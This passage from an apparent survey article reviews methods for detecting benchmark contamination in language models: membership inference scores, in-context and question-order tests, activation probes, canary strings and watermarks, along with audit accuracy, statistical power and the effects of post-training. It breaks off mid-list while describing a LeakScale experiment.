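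Shi and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.72 for Min-K% Prob and 0.67 for loss. Their test set, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia event articles created before 2017 and others created from 2023 on. The newer articles were not in the training data, but they also contain new names and topics, so a method can score well by detecting an article's date rather than whether the model was trained on it.

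In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and took unseen passages from a part of the Pile that was held out of training. They then repeated the Wikipedia test with unseen articles from August 2023 or later. The table shows the AUROC for the 12-billion-parameter model.

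| Test | Unseen articles from the same period | Newer unseen articles |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with altered versions | 0.520 | 0.626 |

When the passages were properly matched, the five tests performed close to chance. None had an AUROC above 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code.

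Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that models are usually trained on each text only about once, and the tests worked better on models trained for more passes over their data. The second is that text left out of training overlaps with the training data. In held-out medical papers, for example, 41 percent of the seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data.

The tests are also sensitive to small edits. When Duan and colleagues replaced one token with a random token in passages the model had seen, the loss test flagged those passages even less often than passages the model had never seen. The test could miss a benchmark question in the same way if the copy in the training data differs slightly from the auditor's.

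Heavier exposure is easier to detect. Shi and colleagues mixed 200 questions from each of four benchmarks into 27 million tokens of text and continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture. Min-K% Prob separated these questions from others in the same benchmarks with an average AUROC of 0.86. Plain loss did almost as well, at 0.84. But the result depended on the learning rate, which controls how strongly each training step changes the model. When the rate was ten times lower, the AUROC for one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

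Better measures have helped only a little. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a comparison on five open models in which Min-K% Prob averaged between 0.56 and 0.62, depending on text length. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) used a test that takes far more computation because it requires training many reference models. It did better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This suggests that a single exposure often leaves too faint a trace for any test of one item to detect.

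A whole benchmark offers more evidence than one question. With 5,000 seen and 5,000 unseen items, an AUROC of 0.52 would be about 3.5 standard errors above chance. But it is hard to find thousands of unseen items that match the seen ones. Two other whole-dataset tests don't need matched unseen items.

### CoDeC: adding related examples

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use the model's own reaction to extra context as the comparison. Their method, CoDeC, is the grey-box relative of Lau and colleagues' count of flips:

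1. Compute the average log probability of an item's tokens.
2. Put one or more other items from the same dataset in front of it, and compute the average again.
3. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 2.
4. Repeat this for every item. The score is the share of items for which the difference is negative.

If the added examples make 120 of 1,000 questions less probable, the score is 12 percent. As in the audit based on flips, added examples usually help on unseen data and can hurt on seen data, so a high score suggests exposure. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

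Across 13 open models with known training data, CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. The unseen datasets were newer than the models, so this comparison has the same weakness as WikiMIA. In a fairer check, four models were trained further on chosen datasets. CoDeC's scores rose above 90 percent every time, including for datasets the models had not seen before.

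CoDeC's main weakness is that it detects familiarity with a type of text, so it can't show whether a model was trained on particular questions. After further training on part of MMLU, a model also had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not been trained on. A model trained only on a benchmark's public training split, which is allowed, could presumably get a high CoDeC score on the test split too.

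Unseen datasets can score as high as 60 percent, especially if their items vary so much that the added examples are little better than noise. Zawalski and colleagues therefore treat only scores above 80 percent as a warning sign on their own, and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. Most of the more than 40 recent models they audited scored well below 80 percent. The largest models generally scored very low, which the researchers interpret as a sign of generalization. But larger models may also make better use of examples in the prompt, which could lower their scores even on data they have seen.

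### The order of the questions

A benchmark file lists its questions in a fixed order, and the order usually has no meaning. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues turn this into a test. Suppose the ferry question comes just before a question about a bakery. A model that trained on the file may find the bakery question more probable right after the ferry question than anywhere else. A model that never saw the file has no reason to. The test has four steps:

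1. Join the questions in their published order, and compute the log probability of the whole text.
2. Do the same for m random shuffles of the questions.
3. Count the shuffles with a log probability at least as high as the published order's, and call this number C.
4. The p-value is (1 + C) / (m + 1).

This is the same formula as in Cooper and colleagues' conformal test, with shuffles as the controls. Shuffles are ideal controls because they contain exactly the same questions as the published version, so they cannot differ from it in difficulty, style or date. If the published order is random and the model never saw it, that order is equivalent to any other shuffle, however predictable the text is. The false-positive guarantee is therefore exact and needs no assumptions about the model.

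The test requires the question order to be arbitrary. Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates can make the published order more probable for any model. Oren and colleagues tried the test on models that could not have seen MMLU, because they were older or had trained only on medical text. It still flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, which the researchers then left out. A benchmark's creator can prevent these false positives by shuffling the questions before release and saying so.

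As in the conformal test, a very small p-value requires a very large number of controls, which here are shuffled orders. A faster version cuts the file into about 50 pieces. For each piece, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This version can give very small p-values, but its false-positive guarantee is only approximate.

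To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. Both versions of the test detected all seven sets that appeared 10 or more times and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment with 1 to 7 copies, detection became reliable at about four.

The test cannot detect leakage if the training data did not keep the questions in their published order. Someone may have shuffled the file, the training data may store each question as a separate document, or questions may have leaked one at a time through forum posts. In each case, the model could have memorized every answer without assigning a higher probability to the published order than to any other. The test also requires the probabilities the model assigns to long input texts, which few commercial providers now supply.

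Oren and colleagues tested four real general-purpose models from 2019 to 2023 on eight benchmarks, with mostly negative results. The strongest evidence of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions. They caution that this is borderline after allowing for the number of tests. The other results make it unlikely that the training data contained many copies of these files in their original order, but they do not rule out single copies or scattered questions.

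### Looking inside the model

An investigator with access to a model's weights can examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *MemLens* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a memorized answer should appear early in this computation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last one produces a prediction. A technique called the logit lens applies the final prediction step to earlier layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. If a model has memorized that the ferry answer is 48, the digit 4 might already dominate in an early layer, whereas it should emerge later if the model has to calculate the answer.

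He and colleagues called this version "an oversimplification", because several digits often stay active through many layers even on unseen problems. They therefore record the probabilities of all ten digits in every layer and train a small neural network to classify the pattern. On average, the probability still concentrated on one digit in an earlier layer for memorized problems than for unseen ones.

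With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier flagged 95.6 percent of the problems labelled as memorized and 5.6 percent of those labelled as clean. When the problems were reworded, these rates fell to 63.1 and 2.2 percent. When the problems were translated into French, it flagged only 20.0 percent of those labelled as memorized.

The labels make these figures hard to trust. The memorized problems came from MATH-500 and older AIME rounds, and the clean ones from AIME 2025, MinervaMath and LiveMathBench. Because the benchmarks' answers differ in format, the classifier could have learned to recognize the benchmarks rather than memorization. He et al. also treat all the clean benchmarks as newer than the models, although MinervaMath dates from 2022.

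Another experiment, by He and colleagues, avoids this problem by using the same questions before and after exposure. They trained a model on clean problems for 32 passes. The share that the classifier flagged rose from 2.2 percent to as much as 45.1 percent, so the classifier does respond to that training. But it still missed more than half of the problems, even though the model now answered 78.5 percent correctly.

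*Excess Separability*, an August 2026 study by Florian Braun, examines a more general approach. To look for familiarity, a simple classifier called a linear probe is trained to separate benchmark questions from unseen ones by the model's activations. The probe will use any difference between the texts, so its success doesn't by itself show that the model is familiar with the benchmark. On WikiMIA, Braun separated the two groups with about 86 percent accuracy without using the model under audit.

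Subtracting the accuracy of a text-only classifier is an unreliable correction. Braun tested it on simulated activations that contained no memorization. The false-positive rate rose from 3 to 99 percent as the text-only classifier received more features, because the extra features made it less accurate. An auditor could therefore produce a finding of contamination by choosing a large set of text features.

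Braun's own protocol instead measures how the classifier's accuracy changes from layer to layer. It subtracts the pattern found when the same classifier separates two groups of unseen questions, because that pattern shows how ordinary differences in text appear inside the model. In simulations, the protocol controlled false positives fairly well.

Braun then applied it to models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated with a random part of PIQA, a commonsense benchmark. The rest of PIQA provided matched controls. One of four audits gave a p-value of 0.0075, on questions that appeared 7 times in training. But neither audit of questions that appeared 50 times was significant. The correction was also an estimate, and including its uncertainty raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Braun therefore did not confirm contamination in any of the models.

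The activation probe failed to detect that these models had trained on the questions. The order test gave a p-value of practically zero for PIQA with 50 copies in the training data. A negative result from an activation probe is therefore weak evidence that a model did not train on the benchmark.

### Canary strings

Creators can make a benchmark easier to trace by planting a mark in it before release. The simplest mark is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that appears in every benchmark file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If they don't, the model may memorize the string, and anyone can then ask the model to complete it. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the results published for GPT-4 left out BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, because the model had memorized the benchmark's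 canary string.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) gives a procedure for detecting a canary. Its canary is 28 characters long and contains the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and six arbitrary characters. A program searches the model's output for the exact string, then for near matches. The similarity of a near match is 1 − d/28, where d is the number of single-character changes between it and the canary, so one wrong character gives 0.96. But 22 of the 28 characters are easy to guess. A model that wrote those and got the last six wrong would score about 0.79 without having memorized anything, so the threshold for counting a near match must be well above that.

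A model's ability to reproduce a benchmark's canary string is evidence that it saw the string in training, but not necessarily the benchmark's questions. The string may also appear in a paper about the benchmark, in a list of canaries for developers to filter, or in a file that contains no test items.

The questions can also spread without the canary, because people who copy a question into a forum post seldom include the string. A developer who removes every file with a canary will still miss those copies, and the model will be trained on the questions but not the string. A dishonest developer can also delete the canary and keep the rest of the file, so the method depends on developers' cooperation, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) warns.

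AgentFairBench uses the same canary string in its public repository and on its private questions. If a model produced the string, its maintainers would treat this as evidence of a private leak only if the model's developers had no access to the repository, which is hard to establish because the repository is public. A separate string for the private questions would give clearer evidence of a private leak.

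Canaries also have to be added before anyone copies the benchmark. As Braun notes, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU have none, and adding one now would not mark existing copies.

### Watermarked questions

A watermark spreads the mark through the wording of the questions, so it is harder to lose in copying. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, do this by having a language model reword every question before release:

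1. The creator chooses a secret key.
2. At each step of the rewording, the key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The rewording model becomes more likely to choose a green token.
3. To audit a model, the investigator feeds it the published questions and records its most probable next token at each position.
4. The investigator counts how many of these predictions are green, skipping repeated combinations of context and prediction.

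One ARC question was originally an unfinished sentence, which the model had to complete by naming what, besides mass, determines an object's acceleration. The reworded version, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", has 73 percent green tokens.

If a model never trained on the questions, its predictions don't depend on the key, so each has a 50 percent chance of being green. Training on the questions makes the model more likely to repeat their word choices, so it predicts green tokens more often. If s of N predictions are green, the p-value is the probability of at least s heads in N fair coin tosses. With 10,000 predictions, the expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. A count of 5,155 would be 3.1 standard deviations above the expected number, giving a p-value of about 0.001.

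Sander and colleagues tested this by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They inserted watermarked versions of ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge (the harder part of ARC) and part of MMLU at regular intervals during the middle half of training. The p-value was about 0.001 when the exposure was enough to raise accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5 points, and near 0.5 for models without exposure.

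This is a good result because the test detected exposure at about the level where it began to affect the score noticeably. The main uncertainty is whether this holds at larger scale, since the three benchmarks together had about 500,000 tokens, a much larger share of 10 billion than of the trillions that large models train on.

The rewording did little harm to the benchmarks. Three Llama models got similar scores on the original and watermarked versions of ARC-Easy and ranked in the same order on both. On MMLU, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 38 to 42 percent, but rewording without a watermark also raised it.

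The p-value is the probability that a model not trained on the benchmark would get a count at least as high as the one observed. Sander and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark, but for a flagged model that probability also depends on how common such training is.

Anyone with the key can run the test on an open model, but the developer of a closed model has to run it or supply the predictions.

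Other schemes use the key to create matched controls. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the creator publishes a version watermarked with one key and keeps versions made with other keys private. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the published version than to the private ones, it probably trained on the published version. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) reports detecting watermarked datasets that each made up less than 0.001 percent (50,000 tokens) of the 5 billion tokens in a model's further training.

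If the original questions leak before the creator rewords them to add a watermark, the leaked copies have no mark. Rewording the watermarked questions again would probably remove most of the mark, but a model can still learn the answers from those copies.

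## How often contamination audits are right

Researchers who invent a contamination test usually try it on large text collections, where unseen text from the same source is easy to find. Benchmarks are much smaller, and matched unseen questions are rare. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three methods under conditions closer to a real audit. They used 25 models and knew whether each had been trained on the text being tested. Of the 335 verdicts, 201 (60 percent) were correct.

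### Where the errors came from

One of the methods was CoDeC, which checks whether related examples make a text less probable. The other two are forms of dataset inference, which combines weak evidence from many texts. LLM Dataset Inference has four steps:

1. Take the suspect dataset and a comparison set that the model never saw.
2. For every text in both, compute several measures based on token probabilities, such as loss.
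3. Use some of the texts to train a simple classifier that combines the measures into one score.
4. On the remaining texts, use a t-test to check whether the suspect dataset scores higher on average. A p-value below 0.1 counts as evidence of training.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses artificial text in place of a comparison set of unseen text. A small language model trains on part of the suspect dataset, then generates new endings for other texts in it. One classifier labels endings as real or artificial from their wording alone, and a second also uses the audited model's token probabilities. If the second classifier is more accurate, the audited model probably trained on the real endings.

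Adding up the published results by method gives these totals, with inconclusive verdicts counted as errors:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | False alarms when the comparison set doesn't match, misses on small datasets |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | Similar scores for the seen and unseen parts of a dataset |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | Missed 18 of 19 real exposures |

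All of LLM Dataset Inference's errors on OLMo 2 were false alarms. The three OLMo 2 models were trained on the training split of GSM8K, but not on MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. The audit compared each benchmark's training split with its test split and flagged MMLU and DROP for every model. The t-test probably detected a difference in difficulty or style between the two splits. Answering "not trained on" every time would have been correct in 15 of these 18 cases, while LLM Dataset Inference was correct in 12 and CoDeC in 9.

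The same method made the opposite error with seven medical models. It missed the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical licensing questions, for all seven, and the training split of MedMCQA for three. It flagged no test splits.

CoDeC flagged all 32 samples of text from the Pile, although the models had never seen half of them. This fits its inventors' finding that it responds to familiarity with a kind of text. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

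Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because benchmarks are too small for it. A generator trained on 2,000 texts produced such poor endings that a text-only classifier could spot them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90, so the audited model's probabilities added little. When the generator was trained on nearly the whole text collection, the text-only AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, and all nine remaining errors were misses.

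Zarzecki and colleagues also audited commercial developers' open models, whose training data is not fully public. LLM Dataset Inference flagged every model family except Gemma 3 for GSM8K's training split, and the researchers infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on that split. This is weak evidence, since the same test missed known training on MedQA-USMLE all seven times.

### Eight assumptions about exposure

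A test that works without the training data has to assume that exposure changes a model's behavior in a particular way. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 papers and identified eight such assumptions. Earlier studies had shown that four can fail. Fu and colleagues tested two more and retested one.

| What exposure supposedly does | Who showed that it can fail |
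|---|---|
| Makes a text more probable than unseen texts | Earlier studies, and Fu and colleagues |
| Makes it more probable than altered versions of itself | Earlier studies |
| Makes it more probable than it is under a model that never saw it | Earlier studies |
| Lets the model reproduce the text from its opening | Fu and colleagues |
| Lets the model supply a missing key detail | Not tested |
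| Makes the model's output vary less | Fu and colleagues |
| Lets the model produce items when given the dataset's name | Earlier studies |
| Makes the score fall when the items change | Not tested |

In each test, Fu and colleagues compared up to 1,000 seen and 1,000 unseen texts from the same dataset. On text from the main training stage, the average AUROC was 0.49 to 0.53, which is close to guessing. Results varied widely on text from supervised post-training. For one set of medical texts, a measure based on the probability of the first 200 tokens reached 0.994. The measure for the reproduction assumption, which counts how many of the true tokens are among the model's top few predictions, scored below 0.5 on the same texts, so one measure can miss exposure that another detects.

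These assumptions can fail, but they may still hold in some conditions. The models had gone through their main training data only once or twice, and a benchmark with dozens of copies online would leave a stronger trace. The measure for reproduction is only a rough stand-in for prefix completion, because the model never has to continue the text by itself. The assumption about variation is also doubtful because Liang and colleagues' DVD test relies on the opposite idea, that a model's answers vary more on questions it has seen in another form.

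### False alarms in prefix completion

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) directly measured the false-positive rate of prefix completion by giving seven open models the openings of 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 and counting how often each scoring rule reported memorization.

| Share of the problem shown | Exact match | ROUGE-L of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 13.1% |

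Three of the models may have seen the 2025 problems. On the 2026 problems alone, which are newer than all seven models, exact match still had a false-positive rate of 6.2 percent at the 80 percent cut. The false-positive rate of zero at the 60 percent cut is reassuring, but it comes from seven models answering the same 60 problems, so the rate could be higher on other kinds of question.

How often the ROUGE-L rule flags a model depends heavily on how many words the model has left to complete. On MATH-500, the rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5 percent of the problems with at most 8 words left and 5.5 percent of those with at least 25. It flagged none of the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family on problems with at least 25 words left. Anand recommends requiring at least 15 remaining words.

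To separate recall from guessing, Anand also checked how other model families completed each problem, and counted a flag only if their median ROUGE-L was below 0.5. This reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6 to 11.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and to under 2 percent for the five models from other families. The comparison removes flags for endings that any model could guess, but also for endings that several families have memorized. This is a real risk here because most of the models come from Alibaba's Qwen line or were built on it.

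### How many questions an audit needs

An audit can find nothing because the model is clean or because the audit has too little power. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show how to calculate the power in advance. The calculation uses three quantities:

- α, the exposed fraction, is the share of the benchmark's questions that the model trained on.
- m is the number of questions in the audit.
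- e, the efficacy, measures how well the detector separates seen questions from clean ones. It is the difference between their mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores.

If a share α of the questions leaked, the average score rises by αe clean standard deviations. Chance moves the average of m questions by about 1/√m standard deviations, so the rise is αe√m times as large as the typical chance movement. A false-positive rate of 5 percent requires a threshold of 1.645 on this scale. To exceed that threshold 80 percent of the time, the expected rise has to be about 0.84 higher, or 2.486 in all. Solving for m gives the planning rule:

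m ≈ (2.486 / (αe))²

With an exposed fraction of 0.1 and an efficacy of 0.5, the audit needs (2.486 / 0.05)², or about 2,470 questions. With 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, it could reliably detect exposure only if more than about 35 percent of the questions were exposed. If 10 percent were exposed, it would detect this about 17 percent of the time.

The next table gives the smallest exposed share that an audit would detect with 80 percent power. The AUROC figures are based on the assumption that scores for seen and clean items follow bell curves of equal width.

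| Questions | Efficacy 0.1 (AUROC 0.53) | Efficacy 0.5 (AUROC 0.64) | Efficacy 1 (AUROC 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 91% | 45% |
| 198 | None | 35% | 18% |
| 500 | None | 22% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 56% | 11% | 6% |

"None" means the audit would lack this power even if every question had leaked. The left column is realistic for text seen once in the main training stage. In Duan and colleagues' matched comparison, the loss test had an AUROC of 0.516, which corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.06. At that efficacy, an audit would need about 1,900 questions to detect a fully leaked benchmark.

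The rule also assumes that the auditor knows the average score of clean questions exactly. An auditor who estimates it from matched controls needs twice as many questions, plus one control for each question.

Combining the scores better can improve a test only up to a limit. Shihab and colleagues define a quantity ρ that measures how much information about exposure the chosen kind of model output contains. If r is how many times more likely an output is for a seen question than for a clean one, ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over clean questions. No detector's efficacy can exceed ρ, and no test's power can exceed its false-positive rate plus ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1), where α is the share of questions exposed and m is the number of questions. With ρ at 0.5, 198 questions, 10 percent exposure and a 5 percent false-positive rate, the limit on power is about 45 percent. If exposure does not affect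 the output, ρ is zero and no number of questions is enough to detect it.

### Where the planning rule fails

The rule relies on a bell-curve approximation that can be poor for small samples. When exposure leaves a strong trace, the recommended sample size is sometimes only a few dozen items or fewer, which Shihab and colleagues found is too few. They further trained small models on a random half of a text collection and kept the other half as controls. In all nine setups that passed their checks, the actual power at the recommended sample size was below the intended 80 percent, ranging from 1 to 74 percent. The recommended size was typically about 59 percent of the number of items needed.

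The efficacy estimates did not cause the problem, because they were similar on fresh data. The bell-curve approximation and a conservative significance test probably both contributed, but Shihab and colleagues did not separate their effects. They got better plans by repeatedly drawing samples from the measured scores and running the actual test on each one. These plans gave 78.5 to 92 percent power in eight setups, and in the ninth the procedure did not produce a recommended number.

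The rule did better when the recommended samples were larger. In three runs with planted benchmark questions, the recommended sizes were between 208 and 371, and samples of 256 or 512 were enough. The researchers tested only powers of two, so the true requirement may have been lower. The figure of 2,470 is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of the problem, though not an exact requirement.

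How well an audit works also depends on the form in which the questions leaked. Shihab and colleagues took up to 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading benchmark, and added four copies of each to the data for further training of a 160-million-parameter model. They measured how much the loss separated planted questions from held-out ones, and subtracted the separation in a matched run without planted questions.

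| What the training data contained | Separation, in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Verbatim questions and answers | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.70 |
| Questions with shuffled word order | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

If these values were efficacies, detecting 10 percent exposure would take about 610 questions for verbatim copies, 1,260 for paraphrases and 3,190 for shuffled text. The order was the same in all five repetitions. However, only 138 of the 200 questions had an acceptable paraphrase, so the doses were not equal, and results from one very small model may not generalize. The test could not detect leaked answer keys at all (last row), which is a concern for audits that look for them.

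### What post-training does to the signal

Most of these experiments audited models soon after exposure, but commercial models are then trained further. Reasoning models usually get supervised training on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

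Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model, and used the other half as controls. After this training, five of the ten detectors were close to chance. The best was LiRA, which compares the model with a reference model and assumes that the auditor has data similar to the training data. Its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for a detector that uses only the model's loss. After reinforcement learning on other questions, LiRA fell to 0.80 and the loss detector to 0.61. After a longer run of 156 steps, the loss detector was close to chance.

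After reinforcement learning, an auditor would have found less evidence of contamination, but the benchmark scores stayed inflated. The contaminated model averaged 45.6 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for a model trained on clean data in both stages, so the contaminated model had not simply forgotten the questions.

Wang and colleagues trace much of the effect to the limit that GRPO and similar algorithms place on each update. When they removed the limit, the AUROC of the loss test fell by 2 points instead of 14. They argue that the limit mostly blocks updates from unusual correct answers, which are more common on unseen questions. Training then strengthens the typical answers to those questions until they are about as probable as the answers to seen ones. Their proof assumes reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, but this experiment did not train on them, so the comparison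 with and without the limit is better evidence than the proof.

Contamination at the very end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took four models that already reasoned well and trained them only on benchmark questions with worked solutions. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points, but LiRA's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.66, and most detectors were near 0.5. The training also made answers to the unseen half of each benchmark more probable, by a similar amount. Detection is therefore hard partly because practice on some questions carries over to others of the same kind, which is also the problem that soft contamination poses for the abstraction probe.

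### Exposure during reinforcement learning

If a model meets a benchmark question only during reinforcement learning, there may be little trace in its token probabilities to begin with. Supervised training directly raises the probability of a given text. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever correct answer the model produces, so it does not push the model towards one fixed wording. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, found that existing detectors were close to chance in this case. Their alternative, Self-Critique, looks for a model that can't leave a familiar solution path:

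1. The model answers the question, and the investigator records the entropy at every token. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it is near zero when one token dominates.
2. The model sees its own answer and has to solve the question in a different way. The investigator records the entropies again.
3. The investigator calculates how similar the two sequences are, with a penalty if their lengths differ. High similarity counts as evidence of exposure.

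Tao and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 30 percent over earlier detectors. Their method could wrongly flag a question that has only one natural solution, since any model would repeat itself. It also needs token probabilities.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, use internal activations instead. They remove key information from a question and from similar questions, then measure whether the model's activations change unusually for the original question. For one model, LIMR, the AUROC was 0.80, and the method found 46 percent of the training problems at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. But the test for each model used only 30 training problems and 30 problems from AIME 2026. Five percent of 30 is one or two problems, so the measured false-positive rate is very uncertain. The two groups also come from different sources and may differ in ways unrelated to training.

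Missing contamination from reinforcement learning may matter less than missing contamination from supervised training. In Wang and colleagues' short training runs, adding benchmark questions only during reinforcement learning did not clearly raise scores.

### Signals that survive

Supervised post-training seems to weaken the evidence less. Contamination in Wang and colleagues' model remained detectable after four more passes of supervised training on clean data. Lau and colleagues also ran their context-flip audit on open models before and after post-training on supervised examples and, for some models, human preferences. The AUROC for separating whole datasets stayed at 0.968 for the two Pythia models, fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for OLMo 7B, and rose slightly for the two RWKV-4 models. The audit could still tell the datasets apart after post-training, though differences in date may explain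 some of this separation.

Verbatim recall is more fragile. Anand tested a model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on solutions from its R1 reasoning model. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, this model completed 2.6 percent of the problems exactly, compared with 54.6 percent for the original model in Wu and colleagues' test. This result is compatible with Lau and colleagues' finding, because they supply the true text before every token they test, while prefix completion requires the model to reproduce the rest of the problem by itself.

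All these studies concern traces that ordinary training leaves or removes, but a developer trying to hide contamination could defeat many current tests.

### Reporting that an audit found nothing

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method and the access, and not as evidence of clean training data. In *Excess Separability*, Braun makes a similar point, that a negative result is useful if it comes with a stated detection floor, the weakest exposure the test could have found. Together with Shihab and colleagues' work on power, this suggests that a report should state:

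- the kind of exposure the test can detect, such as verbatim copies, rewordings or answers alone
- the exact model version, its post-training as far as anyone outside knows it, and the auditor's access to it
- the source of the matched controls, the false-positive rate on them, and whether a classifier that sees only the text can tell them from the benchmark
- the number of independent questions, counting several versions of one question once
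- the detector's efficacy, how the auditor measured it, and the smallest exposed share the audit could have detected
- the dates of the benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 questions against 1,000 matched controls with an efficacy of 0.5 and finds no contamination. Estimating the clean average from the controls halves the effective number of questions to 500, so by the planning rule the audit had 80 percent power only if the model had trained on at least 22 percent of the questions. If the model had trained on 150 of them, the audit would have missed it nearly half the time.

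For a closed model, the auditor usually has no questions that the model is known to have seen, so can't measure the efficacy. The auditor can instead report the detectable share for a range of assumed efficacies. For a benchmark of 198 questions, that share is 18 percent if the efficacy is 1 and 35 percent if it is 0.5. If the efficacy is 0.1, the audit would probably miss even a complete leak.

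## How much exposure changes a score

Even a perfectly reliable audit would show only that a model had been exposed to a benchmark, not how many points the exposure added. Measuring the effect requires knowing the score the model would have got without the exposure, which nobody can observe in a finished model. Researchers either estimate that score from questions the model didn't see or run experiments in which they control the exposure.

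### Comparing matched and clean questions

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, took the first approach with a method called ConTAM. Like the developers' own comparisons of "dirty" and "clean" questions, it starts with a search of the training data. The estimated gain is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the clean questions. If a share f of the questions has a match in the training data, and the model's accuracy is d on those and c on the clean ones, then

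estimated gain = f × (d − c).

Suppose 40 percent of a benchmark's questions have a match, and a model gets 80 percent of the matched questions right but only 60 percent of the clean ones. The estimated gain in its overall score is 8 points.

Singh and colleagues applied this to 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Of the four ways they tried to score overlap, the most useful counted only the longest single passage that a question shared with the training data. The others added up short matches from unrelated documents, so a question full of stock phrases could get a high score. For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The gains for the largest Pythia models were roughly 2 to 8 points. On COPA and SIQA, up to about half of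 the questions had matches, but there was no measurable gain.

These estimates are hard to interpret because matched questions may differ from clean ones in other ways. A famous question is more likely to be in the training data, but it may also be easier, or the web may have better explanations of its subject. In the example above, a model that had never seen any of the questions might also get 80 percent of the matched questions and 60 percent of the clean ones right. The formula would then give a gain of 8 points when the true gain was zero.

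For each model and benchmark, ConTAM sets its threshold at the amount of overlap where the gain is most statistically significant, so chance differences also tend to push the estimate up. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, and that a search over unsuitable overlap measures could favor ones that flag easy questions.

A developer can get a better estimate by planting some test questions in the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes using these questions to calibrate a predictor of memorization, which then helps correct the score on the rest of the benchmark. The paper tests the method on the *Hubble* models, using simulated 500-question tests in which 30 percent of the questions are contaminated. It takes the true score from the twin model trained without the insertions. In some simulations, the contaminated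 questions are easier or harder than the others, the case in which ConTAM gives misleading results. The correction still requires the planted questions to leave the same traces as accidental leaks, and only the developer can plant them.

### Two adapters trained on opposite halves

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), a September paper by a different Singh, avoids the problem by comparing every task with itself. The experiment had five steps:

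1. Write a programming task with one value missing. For example, a Python function has to keep all records above a threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task has a unique key, and a private registry links the key to one of the four values. Nothing in the task reveals which one.
2. Run the program with each value. Keep the task only if one value passes every hidden test and each of the others fails at least a quarter of them.
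3. Divide the tasks into two halves, balanced for program structure and the position of the right answer.
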